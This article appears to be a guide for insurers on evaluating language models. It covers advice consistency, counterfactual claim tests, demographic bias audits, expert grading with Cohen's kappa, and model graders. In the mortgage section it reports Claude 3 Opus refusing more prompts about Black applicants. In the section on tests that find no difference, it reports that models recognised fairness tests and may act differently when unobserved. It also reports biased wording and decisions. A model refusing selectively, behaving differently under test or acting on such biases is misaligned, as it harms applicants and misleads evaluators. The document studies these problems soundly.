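Zhang and colleagues also tested two remedies on three of their models. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the text cut it to 6.7%, about the same as the background rate. The same advice applies to text for human readers, and software can add both probabilities automatically wherever they are known. Consistent answers are not necessarily right, though, and most of the scenarios had no agreed right answer to check against.

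None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models they tested gave clearly more consistent advice under plain paraphrase than the older ones did under changes of tone, but an insurer would still need to test its own system with changes of emphasis.

### Changing a fact that matters

The reverse test has had less attention, though it may reveal more serious faults. *InsClaimBench* (2026) applies it to auto, property and health insurance claims. The benchmark has 3,405 pairs of claim files that differ in a few facts, and insurance rules determine which conclusions should change. In an invented example, a burst pipe floods a kitchen in one file, and a river floods it in the other. If the policy excludes river floods, the conclusion about coverage should change, but not the conclusion about whether the customer had paid the premium.

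The table gives the results for three broad conclusions: whether the customer is eligible to claim, what caused the loss, and whether the policy covers it.

| Model | Changed when it should have | Stayed the same when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.8% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 88.8% |
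| Qwen3.5 27B | 51.8% | 93.8% |

Even the best model missed about three in ten of the necessary changes. Qwen3.5 27B was the steadiest model when its advice should have stayed the same, so an insurer that chose by flip rate alone would have picked it. But it was also the worst at changing its advice when it should have.

Models did better on narrow questions about single rules, where they made 70% to 85% of the necessary changes. Part of the difficulty was working out how a new fact affected the payout. Even when a model had the original payout right and judged every changed rule correctly, it got the new payout wrong in 9% to 19% of pairs.

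Errors in the benchmark probably explain only a small part of this. Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the case families without seeing the reference answers, and agreed with those answers on 93% to 98% of the broad conclusions. But a model wrote the claim files, which are tidier than real ones. The researchers also don't report how often the models' conclusions changed when the text stayed the same.

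The reverse test can also expose omissions that matched rewrites can't. A model that always leaves out the 46-year-old applicant's heart tests could have a flip rate of zero. But its summary will stay the same when the evaluator changes the results from normal to abnormal, and an underwriter who sees identical summaries of the two files will know that something important is missing.

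## Comparing how different people are described on the same facts

A model can make the same recommendation for two people but describe them differently. Suppose an insurer copies the file of the 46-year-old applicant, changes only the applicant's sex, and runs the model on both versions. The model recommends referral each time, so the flip rate is zero. But the model writes that the man "receives treatment for high blood pressure" and that the woman "suffers from high blood pressure that requires treatment". Both statements are true, but a senior underwriter may think the woman is sicker and charge her more.

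Nobody would notice this in ordinary work, because each underwriter sees only one version. An evaluator has to generate both and compare them.

### How to compare the descriptions

The evaluator copies each real file and changes one attribute in the copy, such as sex, ethnicity, age or postcode. Names are a common way to signal ethnicity, but a single name can also suggest a person's age or social class. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore recommend using several names for each group. A new postcode can also imply a different income, so the two areas should have similar incomes.

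The model then writes about both versions several times, so that the evaluator can allow for random variation. With enough pairs, the evaluator can make four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter explanations for one group | Texts of equal length with different content |
| Sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) | A harsher tone toward one group | A cheerful text that leaves out an illness |
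| Topics, counted with word lists | Fewer mentions of health problems for one group | A vague phrase in place of a diagnosis |
| Single words | "Unable" for men, "requires assistance" for women | Rare words that matter a great deal |

Comparing single words means running one test per word, and a large set of summaries may contain 2,000 different words. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model treated both groups alike. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, about 100 of the 2,000 words would seem to differ by chance alone.

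The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduces these false alarms. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own cut-off, which is 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. The evaluator then finds the last word on the list that meets its cut-off, and accepts that word and all those above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted words should be false alarms. Here is an invented example with four words:

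| Rank | Word | p-value | Cut-off | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "unable" | 0.001 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 2 | "complex" | 0.015 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 3 | "happy" | 0.045 | 0.0375 | No |
| 4 | "garden" | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, "happy" would have counted as a real difference.

### Summaries of care notes

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied this method to social workers' descriptions of the needs of older people, taken from the records of those receiving care from a London local authority. Rickman removed texts that wouldn't make sense with the sex changed, such as notes about a mastectomy, and those over 500 words, which were too long for the available hardware. Llama 3 wrote a version of each remaining text with the sex swapped, and a program discarded any pair whose sentences didn't match in number and length,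 leaving 617 pairs.

Four models summarized both versions at six maximum-length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019, which served as a benchmark.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in sentiment, topics or words. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma used 15,065 terms about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, and 3,623 terms about mental health for men and 3,351 for women. These are some of the words that differed significantly across its 3,702 summaries for each sex:

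| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The first two rows mostly reflect a difference in how Gemma opened its summaries. It often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but began a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs". Five of the six settings capped the summary's length, so the longer opening may have left less room to describe the woman's illnesses.

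Other differences were more clearly harmful. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman, despite her limitations, was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A care manager reading the second pair would probably visit the man first, even though the notes behind the two summaries differed only in the person's sex.

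Rickman also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary used a term that wasn't in the original notes. Gemma therefore mostly left out women's problems rather than inventing men's, and a faithfulness check would have missed these omissions.

Sentiment scores would have been misleading here. Both sentiment tools in the main analysis rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, so an evaluator who used only these tools might have concluded that the model favored women. The women's summaries were more positive partly because they contained less about illness, which puts women at a disadvantage when the local authority allocates care by need. The two tools' scores also barely correlated (0.09). Rickman rejected a third tool because it gave different scores to the original texts and their sex-swapped copies. Any evaluator should check for this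 before trusting a sentiment score.

Word counts can miss differences that are rare but serious. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which isn't a statistically significant difference. But in one pair of summaries, only the woman's added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". That sentence could change how a care manager treats her, so someone should also read a sample of the pairs.

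All four models are now old and small. Rickman argues that such wording could affect how much care people receive, but the study didn't test this. An evaluator could test it by taking Gemma's two summaries of the same notes, one about a man and one about a woman, and making a "Mr Smith" and a "Mrs Smith" version of each. Each care manager should read only one of the four versions. If managers offered 14 hours of care a week after reading the man's summary and 11 after reading the woman's, whichever name was on it, the wording would be responsible. If the hours depended on the name instead, the cause would be the managers' own attitudes.

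### Mortgage decisions and the reasons for them

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured differences in the decisions themselves. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and chose an interest rate.

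The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and gave them interest rates 0.35 points higher. The gaps were wider for people with weaker credit. At a credit score of 654, the gaps were 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for interest. On an average loan of $334,000 over 30 years, the higher rate would add about $99 a month to a Black borrower's payments, or $35,700 in total. Differences in risk don't seem to justify these gaps, because Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of real loans fell behind on payments about equally often.

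All eight models in the study chose higher interest rates for Black applicants, though not all had a gap in approval rates. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Evaluators should therefore compare refusal rates too, because a customer who gets no answer has also been treated differently.

The gaps were smaller when only the applicant's name suggested race, at 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest. This setup is closer to real use, where a model usually sees a name but not a stated race.

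Bowen and colleagues then added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law closed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

Instructions meant to make a model fairer don't always work. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested models on two versions of 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied. The original applications came from areas with large minority populations. The second version replaced the neighborhood's figures with those of a mostly white area with similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap in denials between the versions from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act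 as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Qwen2.5 7B's gap rose from 4.1 to 6.8 points when the prompt asked for fair and lawful decisions.

The four models in this study were small, and the researchers didn't use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. A lender using a larger model might get results closer to those of Bowen and colleagues, but would have to test the model to find out.

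Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons given for each denial, which can differ even when the decision is the same. Mistral 7B denied the two versions at almost the same rate, so a lender that compared only denial rates would have found almost nothing wrong. But when it denied both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic area in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version with the white area. It included "Other" among the reasons in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the alternatives. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other", and a letter that gave no more specific reason might break Regulation B's rule that reasons must be specific.

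Another model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history more often for the minority area in 7 of 15 comparisons. The prompt contained no credit history, so the model had no basis for citing it.

The labels that models assign inside a file can cause similar problems. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing systems, found that models were on average 58.3 percentage points more likely to classify a transaction as foreign when the name on it wasn't English. A loan officer who sees "foreign transfer" may ask for more documents without knowing that the label was based on a name.

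### Emergency care and investment advice

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a 2025 study in Nature Medicine in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected 1.7 million outputs. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical details but different labels for the patient's social background. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients labeled as having high incomes.

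Extra care can do harm, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and a needless psychiatric assessment can delay the right diagnosis. Some labels may be relevant to part of the advice. For example, homelessness matters when a doctor decides whether someone can recover at home, but it doesn't by itself justify an invasive procedure. In an earlier triage audit cited by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model.

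In finance, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed "man" to "woman" in otherwise identical requests to 33 models. The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money in equity funds, which invest in company shares.

Real men and women also ask different questions. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of the gender label, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had Americans write their own requests, then randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to those that didn't reveal the writer's gender. For the same request, the female label lowered GPT-5.2's recommended share of diversified equity funds by 0.54 percentage points, or $540 on savings of $100,000. With the same label, the recommended share was 0.96 points lower for requests written by women than for those written by men. An insurer that only compared its past letters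 to men and women would combine these effects, and could blame the model for differences in what customers asked.

Comparing only the length of advice can miss differences in its content. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) found that GPT-4o's answers to men and women in India differed in length by only about one word on average, but the model assumed that men had higher incomes and projected larger gains for them. Advice can also differ when the customer doesn't mention gender. In *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer gave only the customer's profession and found that ChatGPT's advice was simpler and more patronizing for stereotypically feminine jobs.

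### When a difference is justified

Some differences between summaries are medically necessary. A young woman with stomach pain may be pregnant, so a summary of her notes should report the result of a pregnancy test or point out that there isn't one, while a man's summary needn't mention it. Such cases need the reverse test, in which a doctor lists in advance what should change and the evaluator checks that it does.

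A difference is harder to judge when the attribute is only a rough guide to something relevant. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may treat gender as a clue to how much risk a customer will accept, which is a poor substitute for asking the customer. If the file already states the customer's income, savings and attitude to risk, gender should add little. But Foltyn and Olsson found that giving models more information about the investor reduced the gap without closing it.

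The same attribute can be relevant to one decision and not to another. A 70-year-old may need her savings sooner than a 30-year-old, so she should often get more cautious investment advice. Treating them differently is harder to defend for mortgages, where Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates were 0.17 percentage points higher for 70-year-olds than for otherwise identical 30-year-olds.

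A model's explanation may not help an evaluator decide whether a person's name affected its answer. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models that recommended doctors to patients favored female and minority names over white men's names by one to three percentage points. They never gave gender or race as a reason.

### When a test finds no difference

Several recent tests found no clear bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. This is encouraging for newer models, but they answered only with numbers, so the test couldn't detect differences in how they described people. When shown several copies of one application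 with different names, the models usually identified the request as a fairness test, and they may behave differently when the purpose is less obvious.

Young and Matthews tested 24 setups of 17 models on patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons by race or sex remained significant. Pain ratings were nearly the same for all groups. The evidence on opioids was weaker, because one part of the study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The share of responses giving the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across setups. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no demographic effects in ChatGPT Health.

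A result for one model may not apply to a closely related model, or to the same model on a different task. Llama 3 8B treated men and women alike in Rickman's care summaries, but Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had the largest gap in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues. It denied 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the area was changed to a white one. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and attributes were different.

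An insurer therefore has to test its own product, with its own instructions and files, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. It should also report how high a rate of harmful differences the test could have missed. If reviewers read 100 pairs of summaries and find no harmful difference, the true rate could still be about 3%. For an insurer with 100,000 applicants a year, that could mean 3,000 people who would have been described more or less favorably if they were of the other sex.

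## Grading by human experts

Software can check whether a file supports a claim, but it takes judgment to decide whether a summary gives an underwriter a fair picture of an applicant, so evaluators usually ask experts. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded models' answers. They sorted the studies' criteria into six categories: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Accuracy was a criterion in 56 of the studies, but safety in only 18.

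Of the 71 panels, 47 had five or fewer members, and 22 of those had only one or two. Five-point scales were used in 24 studies, and 23 used rubrics (written lists of scoring criteria) that the researchers created themselves. Five studies didn't define their criteria, and "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. A score of 4 out of 5 in one study therefore can't be compared with a 4 in another.

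### Setting up a panel

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) shows most of the decisions involved in expert grading. For each of 507 vignettes written by Kenyan nurses, the researchers collected one answer from a Kenyan clinician and one from each of five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3.

Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience graded the answers without knowing who had written them. They scored each answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on 11 criteria, including agreement with guidelines, missing information, and the likelihood and severity of any harm. Two physicians scored each answer independently. If their scores differed by one point, the lower score stood. If they differed by more, the two physicians met to discuss it, and if they still disagreed, a third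 physician decided.

The clinicians scored lower than all five models on 9 of the 11 criteria. The gap was widest for omissions, where the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. For the severity of possible harm, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68. Scores were similar for avoiding irrelevant content and demographic bias.

The setup of the comparison favored the models, though. The clinicians, more than half of whom had under a year of experience, were advising a nurse and could assume she knew the basics. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The median clinician's answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ran from 377 to 1,015 words, and a longer answer can leave less out. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may have revealed which answers came from models. The graders also had a heavy workload.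 Because each answer needed two graders, each physician had to grade about 1,000 answers in 26 days, or about 39 a day, on 11 criteria each.

An insurer could use a similar arrangement with a few changes. Its graders need the applicant's full file as well as the summary, and need to know what decision the summary will inform. All the summaries should have the same layout and length limit, so that graders can't easily guess the author. The insurer should also choose graders who can judge each criterion well. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians judged how easily patients would understand an answer, which patients could have judged better.

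The insurer should keep the scores graders gave before any discussion, because they show how much the graders disagreed. It should also ask graders about conflicts of interest. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians declared any ties to the models being tested, and those with a direct conflict took no part in the final decision on the criterion concerned.

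### Three ways to score an answer

| Method | Question for the grader | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | "How clear is this summary, from 1 to 5?" | Qualities that come in degrees | One grader's 3 is another's 4 |
| Yes-no checklist | "Does it say the heart tests were normal?" | Essential facts and dangerous errors | It misses anything not on the list |
| Side-by-side comparison | "Which of these two summaries is better?" | Choosing between two models or two sets of instructions | The better one may still be unsafe |

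A scale works better when each level has a description. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 2 and described what counted as absent, partial or adequate on each item. The researchers tested the scale with an actor playing the patient, then finalized the scoring manual before the study began. For the applicant's summary, a 1 for "explains the chest pain" could mean that the summary mentions heart tests but not their results.

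Each item on a checklist should cover one thing. An item such as "Reports the normal heart tests and the repaid loan" has no right answer if the summary reports only one of them. Two items also shouldn't cover the same fact, or the model will lose points twice for a single omission.

Experts comparing two answers side by side need a way to reject both. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), physicians could choose either answer, "neutral" if they were equally good, or "none" if neither was good enough. Without "none", a summary that omits a patient's heart tests could win against one that also reports a heart attack the patient never had.

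### Cohen's kappa

If two experts grade the same answers, the obvious way to measure agreement is the percentage on which they match. This can be very misleading when serious errors are rare. Suppose two graders each mark 5 of 100 answers unsafe and agree on 2 of them:

| | Grader B: unsafe | Grader B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: unsafe** | 2 | 3 |
| **Grader A: safe** | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 answers, or 94%. But a grader who marked everything safe without reading it would agree with Grader A on 95%.

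Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If each grader marked 5% of answers unsafe at random, both would say "unsafe" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would say "safe" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The grader who marked everything safe would get a kappa of 0.

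Kappa depends on how common the errors are. If each grader marked 50 answers unsafe and they again agreed on 94 of the 100, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.88. An evaluator should therefore report the whole table as well as kappa. Here, the graders agreed that 2 answers were unsafe and disagreed about 6 others, which a third expert should review.

### Agreement in practice

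The Kenyan study used a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, depending on the criterion and who had written the answer. Most of the models' scores were near the top of the scale, which tends to lower kappa for the same reason as in the example above.

Kocaman and colleagues had three physicians compare GPT-4o with two medical models made by John Snow Labs, the company that ran the study. On summaries, the physicians judged the smaller medical model more factual in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 25%. But they hardly agreed on which answers were more factual. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, individual physicians scored between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula. They agreed most about conciseness. The company had trained its models to be brief, so a preference for short answers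 may have influenced the factuality ratings.

The physicians also regraded the same answers two weeks later, and about 17% of their labels changed. This inconsistency limits how closely different graders can agree.

Mohsin measured the low agreement in his company-filings study with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters. The values ranged from −0.07 to 0.13. He calculated alpha separately for each model, so it shows only whether the raters agreed on which of that model's answers were better. The raters did agree on some differences between models, and all five gave DeepSeek a higher average score for conciseness than Gemini. A panel can therefore be useful for comparing models on an obvious quality even when its scores for individual answers are unreliable.

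### Weighted rubrics and penalties

The rubrics in *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2026, give more points to important criteria and subtract points for harmful content. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which physicians used ChatGPT for clinical work, and three or more physicians wrote and reviewed the rubric for each. The benchmark has 525 tasks, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to a set of slides about it (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). A language model, rather than a physician, applies the criteria.

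*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring formula for the original HealthBench. An answer's score is the total points for all the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the most it could have earned. Here is an invented rubric for the summary of the 46-year-old applicant:

| Criterion | Points | Does the summary meet it? |
|---|---|---|
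| Says the heart tests were normal | +10 | No |
| Says she has repaid what she owed | +6 | No |
| Says she receives treatment for high blood pressure | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends referral without a good reason in the file | −6 | Yes |

The summary scores (4 − 6) ÷ 20, or −10%, even though its factual precision was perfect. The result depends heavily on the weights, so one expert shouldn't set them alone. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), a second clinician checked each rubric's weights and looked for missing criteria.

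Rubrics tend to favor long answers, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore subtracts 1.47 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 characters above 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points. The penalty shouldn't lead a model to omit an essential fact, since a short sentence about normal heart tests would lower the score by about 0.1 points.

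In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) show that penalizing length can change which model scores higher. They trained one version of a medical model with a reward that added up points for each criterion, and another with a single overall score for the whole rubric. The first version's answers grew to about twice the length of the second's. It scored higher on HealthBench Professional before the length penalty (68.30 to 64.07) but lower after it (44.57 to 53.45).

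At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access. OpenAI built the test and sells the highest-scoring product. The benchmark deliberately includes many difficult cases, and the score measures how many of the listed points an answer covers, so 43.7 doesn't mean that physicians usually give bad advice.

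### Why graders disagree

Two graders can disagree because one was careless, because the criterion was vague, or because they hold different professional views. The simplest way to find out which is to show them the answer again and ask each to explain their grade.

If a grader says "I missed that sentence", the problem is carelessness. An evaluator can measure carelessness by repeating some answers and including a few with a known error, without telling the graders. Graders who miss the known errors need retraining, shorter sessions or replacement.

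Graders sometimes disagree because they have read the criterion differently. One underwriter might say that a summary of an applicant "describes her heart health fairly" because it mentions her chest pain, while another says it doesn't because the test results are missing. Changing the criterion to "says the heart tests were normal" would settle this. The evaluator should test the criteria on a few answers first, and regrade earlier answers after changing a criterion.

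If graders understand the criterion in the same way, have read the whole answer and still disagree, they probably differ in professional judgment. One underwriter may think that treated high blood pressure and a past episode of chest pain justify a referral even after normal tests, while another doesn't. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. The insurer should decide which view is company policy or accept both answers. Experts can also disagree about published reference answers, as with the physician who doubted that the asthma vignettes clearly called for the emergency room.

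Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 yes-no judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the judgments were "yes", much of their agreement could be due to chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, would be only about 0.36.

Consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Excluding the seven most unusual graders barely changed the rate of disagreement. These results don't rule out carelessness, because occasional slips would be part of the 81.8%, and no physician graded the same case twice, which could have revealed them.

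Missing information was a clearer cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical. Medical uncertainty may have made little difference because graders who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit doubt. Evaluators can therefore prevent some disagreement by adding the missing information to the case. If missing information is part of the test, the rubric should specify how the model should handle it.

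### Fluent errors and the cost of experts

Agreement among graders doesn't guarantee that they are right, because good writing can sway them all. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes research by Wu and Aji in which people and models rated polished answers with factual errors above correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. One remedy is for graders to score facts separately from style, checking the facts against the file before they form an overall impression. An evaluator can also test the graders by giving some of them a well-written summary with a serious error and others a clumsy summary with the same error. If graders catch the error less often in the well-written version, the writing is influencing their judgment.

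Careful grading takes a lot of expert time. In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) estimate that grading one answer on their 13-item scale takes 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, the 3,600 answers in the main part of their planned study would take one grader 900 to 1,200 hours. They therefore plan to have experts grade a small first set and use language models for the rest, provided the models' grades agree closely enough with the experts'.

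An insurer with 100 serious files and 200 ordinary ones would need 150 hours of underwriters' time to have two of them grade every summary, at 15 minutes per grading. It could instead have both grade the serious files and a random 40 of the ordinary ones, and have one grade the remaining 160. That would take 110 hours and still give an estimate of agreement on both types of file.

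## Grading by another language model

Expert grading is slow, so many evaluators have a language model do most of it. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model graders in healthcare, describes a study in which a model took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records and physicians took about 10 minutes. At those speeds, grading 10,000 summaries would take a model 61 hours and physicians about 1,670. Financial work can take even longer to grade. Experts needed tens of hours to grade each report for *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research.

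### How a model grader works

A model grader receives instructions, source documents, a rubric and the text to grade, and returns a verdict with reasons. Experts grade a sample of the same texts to find out how far to trust it. For the summary of the 46-year-old applicant, an insurer could use the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | "Compare the summary with the file. Ignore style and length." |
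| Source documents | The applicant's whole file |
| Rubric | "Does the summary say that the heart tests were normal?" and similar yes-no questions |
| Output | "No", the passage in the file that gives the results, a severity rating and a confidence level |
| Expert check | Two underwriters answer the same questions for a sample of summaries |

Like a human grader, the model needs the whole file, and its instructions must treat omissions as errors. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes a sample grading prompt with a separate entry for critical errors, such as unsafe advice, but missing information alone never counts as one. That rule is reasonable for exam answers, but an insurer that copied the prompt would get no critical-error warning about the missing heart tests.

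Detailed guidelines can bring a model's scores much closer to clinicians' scores. Krolik, Mahal and colleagues had GPT-4o score medical answers from 0 to 3 in *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* (2024). According to Genovese and colleagues, its scores differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.20 points with the first prompt, 0.94 after the researchers added scored examples, and 0.62 after they added guidelines on what matters most. The guidelines came from the medical team whose scores the model had to match, so the model may have improved partly by learning that team's preferences.

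A model can agree with experts on yes-no criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional work in finance and law, the best model graders had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts.

### The Mayo Clinic validation

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), Collaco, Wood and colleagues tested a grader on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Two physicians judged each exchange independently, then settled any disagreements, with a third physician's help if necessary.

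The grader received the patient's question, the assistant's response, the type of operation and approved clinical guidance. It first assessed whether the question was within the assistant's scope, then whether the assistant had handled it properly, which gave four possible classes. The researchers refined the grader's instructions on 132 simulated questions and made no further changes before the real test.

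The grader chose the same class as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The researchers also reduced the four classes to two:

| | Grader: correct | Grader: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians: correct** | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| **Physicians: incorrect** | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The grader recognized 94.6% of the correct responses (878/928) and 90.2% of the incorrect ones (322/357). Collaco and colleagues call the first figure sensitivity and the second specificity because they count "correct" as the positive class. In medical testing, "positive" usually means that the test found a disease, so a reader could easily mistake the sensitivity of 94.6% for the share of errors caught, which was 90.2%.

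The grader marked the response as incomplete or too vague in half of the 50 false alarms. In some of these cases, it may have been stricter than the physicians rather than wrong.

### When errors are rare

The physicians judged 28% of the assistant's responses incorrect, a category that included incomplete answers. With so many errors to find, 322 of the grader's 372 flags (87%) were right. Suppose an insurer uses an equally good grader on 10,000 summaries, of which only 2% are wrong:

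| | Summaries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 180 (90.2%) |
| Right | 9,800 | 529 (5.4%) |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **709 (7.1%)** |

Only about a quarter of the flags are real errors, for the same reason that a detector of invented insurance products can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If the insurer reported the flag rate as its error rate, the reported rate would be more than three times the true one.

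It can correct for this. Let *e* be the true error rate, *d* the share of wrong summaries that the grader flags, and *f* the share of right ones that it flags by mistake. The flag rate is *r* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and solving for *e* gives:

*e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*) = (0.071 − 0.054) ÷ (0.902 − 0.054) ≈ 0.02, or 2%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. The formula assumes that *d* and *f* are the same for the new summaries as for the sample the experts checked. The share of errors can differ between the two, so the insurer can measure *d* and *f* on a sample with far more errors than usual.

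With an expert-checked sample the size of Mayo's, Lee and colleagues' method gives the corrected figure a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.1% to 3.7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from *f*, which applies to 98% of the summaries. If *f* were 6.4%, the same flag rate would mean only 0.8% of the summaries were wrong.

Very small samples can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, three of the four corrected rates were below zero because one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three examples.

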